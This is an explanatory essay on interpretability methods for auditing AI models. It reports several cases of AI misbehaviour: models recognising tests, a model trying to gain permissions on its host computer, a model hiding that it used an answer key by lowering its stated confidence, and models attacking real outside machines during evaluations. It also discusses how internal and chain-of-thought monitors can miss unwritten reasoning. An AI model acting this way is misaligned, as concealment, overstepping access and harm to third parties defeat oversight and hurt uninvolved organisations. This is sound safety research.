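Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* goes through the evidence from the model's internals in Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document describing the model and the tests Anthropic ran on it. A linear probe indicated that the model recognised tests between 8 and 17 per cent of the time. Suppressing the model's representation of being tested modestly increased misuse and cooperation with harmful instructions from the operator,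 but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation.

Suppressing the model's recognition of tests had limited effects, which would be reassuring if the suppression had worked completely. Astral Codex Ten notes that nobody knows whether it removed 1 per cent of that recognition or all of it. Anthropic also built less obvious tests, which avoids disturbing the model's activations.

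Other findings in the card show that a correct label is not enough to predict a latent's effect. In some episodes, Mythos Preview tried to break into the computer it was running on to gain more permissions. Sparse autoencoder latents for security risks and unsafe code were active during these episodes. When the researchers suppressed these latents, the model became more aggressive, apparently because they also contributed to reasoning that an action was dangerous and should be avoided. A developer who treated the latents as signs of bad intent and trained or steered the model away from them would have made it less safe.

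Similarly, directions for positive emotions tended to make destructive acts, such as deleting data, more likely. An auditor who relied only on the labels might have watched for anger or fear instead.

In another episode, the model came across an answer key while working on a question and gave the correct answer with low stated confidence. An activation verbalizer produced an explanation that a very confident answer would look suspicious. Together, these are stronger evidence of concealment than either would be alone, because the low confidence could have been innocent and the verbalizer could have invented the explanation.

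### Investigating real incidents

During 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' computers in four incidents, all during cybersecurity evaluations built by the same partner company. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. This search missed a set of transcripts, one of which contained the fourth incident, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. This second search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

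Investigators need to know what the model took its target to be to judge how worrying an attack is. The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, the model accidentally disabled its intended target and tried eight times to end the exercise before it attacked another machine. It considered that the machine might belong to an unrelated party in only 1 per cent of its blocks of written reasoning. When Anthropic questioned it afterwards, the model described the machine as a target built for the exercise 79 per cent of the time and as a real machine that was still part of the exercise 21 per cent of the time.

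These figures come from the model's written reasoning and its answers to later questions, so they are weak evidence about what it represented during the attack. It could have represented the danger to a real organisation without writing about it, and its later answers may be new interpretations of the transcript. Investigators can run the saved text through the same version of the model to reproduce its activations, then apply a readout to those from the moment of the attack. However, a probe for "this is a real company" would need to work in a long transcript unlike its training examples.

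Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the first three incidents, and another reported by the UK AI Security Institute, partly to weak operational security. It also identifies motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Motivated reasoning is especially hard to establish from text, because the text gives the justification for an action and investigators want to know whether something else drove it.

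### What a clean audit is worth

All of these investigations started from a suspicious test score, a transcript of misbehaviour, or a model known to contain a planted fault. An investigator can find a useful latent even if the dictionary lacks many others, but those gaps weaken any conclusion that the model has no hidden aim.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden aim, and its audits find such aims half of the time and never raise a false alarm. After a clean audit, the chance is

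(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9) ≈ 0.053

or about 5 per cent. If audits found 95 per cent of hidden aims, the chance would fall to about 0.6 per cent. The detection rate matters a great deal, but developers can measure it only on aims that they already know about, most of which they planted themselves. If natural aims are harder to detect, a clean audit is worth less than the developer thinks.

Searching is much easier when researchers can define what they are looking for, as in Anthropic's transcript search. Internet access leaves addresses in transcripts, so researchers can scan every transcript on file for them. The first search still missed an incident because it left out some of the data. Researchers know of no similar signature for hidden aims, and an auditor can't tell how much of a model a feature dictionary fails to cover.

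### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that its mechanistic interpretability team had moved over the past year from ambitious reverse engineering to problems that directly affect whether artificial general intelligence goes well. The team now measures progress by proxy tasks, which it can test on current models and expects to track a more important goal it can't yet test.

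Work on sparse autoencoders was one reason for the change. Nanda recalls that his team spent the first half of 2024 improving measures of reconstruction and learned little about whether the method was useful. The team learned more when it tried the autoencoders on actual tasks, including detecting harmful intent, where a linear probe worked better. He concludes that autoencoders are useful for generating hypotheses about an unfamiliar phenomenon, but steering vectors and linear probes work better when researchers already know which concept they want.

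Another reason is that models have improved. Researchers could not have studied test recognition, as they did in Sonnet 4.5, in a model that rarely recognised tests. Current models show enough worrying behaviour for safety researchers to get direct feedback on their methods.

The team still allows exploratory research, but aims to check after two weeks whether it has produced anything a proxy task can confirm. Nanda also thinks interpretability researchers can help when a developer catches a model doing something alarming, such as adding a security hole to monitoring software. The model might be confused or malicious, and decision-makers may not act without convincing evidence of what happened and why.

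A proxy task can mislead researchers if they optimise for it too much. Suppose the goal is to stop a model from recognising tests, and the proxy is the share of responses in which it mentions being tested. A steering vector could bring that share to zero by preventing the model from mentioning its suspicions, without removing them. Anthropic found that when natural language autoencoders translate a model's activations into text, the text can suggest that the model suspects a test even when its response does not. Researchers would need a second measure to notice that the suspicions remained.

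Nanda calls interpretability "not a silver bullet" for safety and sees it as one layer of protection alongside behavioural tests, output monitoring and limits on what a model can do. This greatly reduces what each interpretability readout must establish, provided the layers fail in different circumstances.

### Reasoning that models do not write down

Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had historically aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. The team now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It also studies models at other levels of abstraction and continues basic research on how they reason and generalise.

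One reason is the growing need for investigations like those into the cybersecurity incidents. Another concerns the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which developers often monitor for signs of misbehaviour. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey adds that, according to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

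If this continues, internal monitors will have to catch more misbehaviour by themselves. Suppose a monitor of written reasoning catches 80 per cent of misbehaviour and an internal monitor catches 50 per cent. If their errors are independent, together they miss 10 per cent. If the first monitor's rate falls to 40 per cent because models write down less of their reasoning, together they miss 30 per cent. The internal monitor would then have to catch about 83 per cent to bring the combined miss rate back to 10 per cent.

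That monitor is also harder to build when the model doesn't write out its reasoning, because researchers often get their labels from cases in which a model states its suspicion or intent. A probe trained on those cases may miss suspicion or intent that the model leaves unstated. Anthropic's changed plan therefore still needs legible representations. It needs fewer of them, but they have to be stable across contexts, including those in which the model's text can't be used to check the probe.

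### The argument from complexity

Some critics had wanted developers to give up on reverse engineering earlier. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and the writer Laura Hiscott made this case in their May 2025 essay *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argue that neural networks are complex systems, with huge numbers of components joined by many weak, nonlinear connections. Scientists rarely understand such systems from the smallest parts upwards. Meteorologists, for example, study pressure and temperature instead of tracing every molecule.

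They also argue from compression. A large model's weights take up terabytes, and people want an explanation that fits in a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, which is at least a billion times smaller. If so short an explanation were adequate, they reason, the model itself could probably have been far simpler. Any short explanation will leave out rare cases, where many of the dangers lie.

This objection is strong against a readable account of everything a model does, but weaker against an account of one property. A reviewer can show that a large program never deletes files by finding every command that could delete one and checking whether it can ever run, without understanding the rest of the program. This works because only a few identifiable commands can delete files. Whether deception in a neural network also depends on a few identifiable parts is an open question, and the many overlapping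 connections that Hendrycks and Hiscott describe are a reason to doubt it.

They also argue from the field's record, listing methods that raised hopes and then disappointed. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter to a classifier, barely changed when researchers randomised some of the classifier's layers. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one clear pattern until researchers tried another data set. A months-long study of Chinchilla found components involved in one task, but they explained the model's performance less well when the task's format changed slightly.

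Hendrycks and Hiscott go too far in concluding that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent". Their essay does not discuss the auditing game, which Marks and colleagues had published two months earlier, and it predates the results on Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview. But the Sonnet 4.5 result supports the approach they favour, because the successful vector came from representation engineering, a top-down method that finds and alters patterns of activity across many neurons.

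Representation engineering, the top-down approach, does not need to list every feature, so it does not require coverage or uniqueness. It still requires linearity and stability when it represents a concept as a fixed direction. A factuality direction that reverses during a conversation is as much of a problem for representation engineering as for any other monitor.

### Reasons to keep aiming for full understanding

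Defenders of ambitious interpretability research accept that it may fail. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* calls interpretability one of the company's highest-risk, highest-reward investments. If it succeeds, researchers could check whether a model's mechanisms fit human values and whether the model deserves trust, which behavioural tests cannot show. The same text says the method must improve before it can handle the thousands of words in a modern model's chain of thought.

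Some researchers also object to choosing projects by their expected usefulness. Important discoveries often came from people who could not have predicted the uses of their work, and a two-week limit might end such work too soon. Nanda agrees that curiosity-driven research can be very powerful. The disagreement is mainly about how many people should pursue it and how long they should continue without a result that others can test.

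The choice also depends on how much time remains. If dangerous systems are a few years away, a tool that finds some faults now may prevent more harm than a complete theory that arrives too late. But the practical tools may work only while models are poor at hiding what they represent. If later models hide it better, developers will need the deeper understanding that the focus on practical tools postpones. If Cammarata is right that neurons are already mostly clean, a full map would be more attainable than either team has assumed.

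### Training models to be easier to read

Another option is to change the model instead of the tools. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and others at OpenAI trained small transformers in which most weights are zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others, whatever the input. The sparsity claim instead concerns how many features are active at a time.

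The number of connections determines how much an auditor has to trace. A layer that links 4,096 inputs to 16,384 neurons has about 67 million connections. If only one in 1,000 had a non-zero weight, about 67,000 would remain, or roughly four per neuron. An auditor could then follow a neuron's inputs one by one, rather than having to decide which of thousands of weak connections to ignore, as in a dense network.

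To find the circuit for a task, Gao and his co-authors removed every part of the model that the task did not need. The circuits that remained were often small enough to understand, with neurons that matched natural concepts and simple connections between them. One task was to close quoted text in a program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it.

For a model of a given size, sparser weights make the circuits easier to read but make the model worse at predicting text. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, far fewer than a commercial model has. They also had some early success using sparse models to explain parts of existing dense ones. Without that link, a developer who wanted a model that people can read would have to accept a weaker one.
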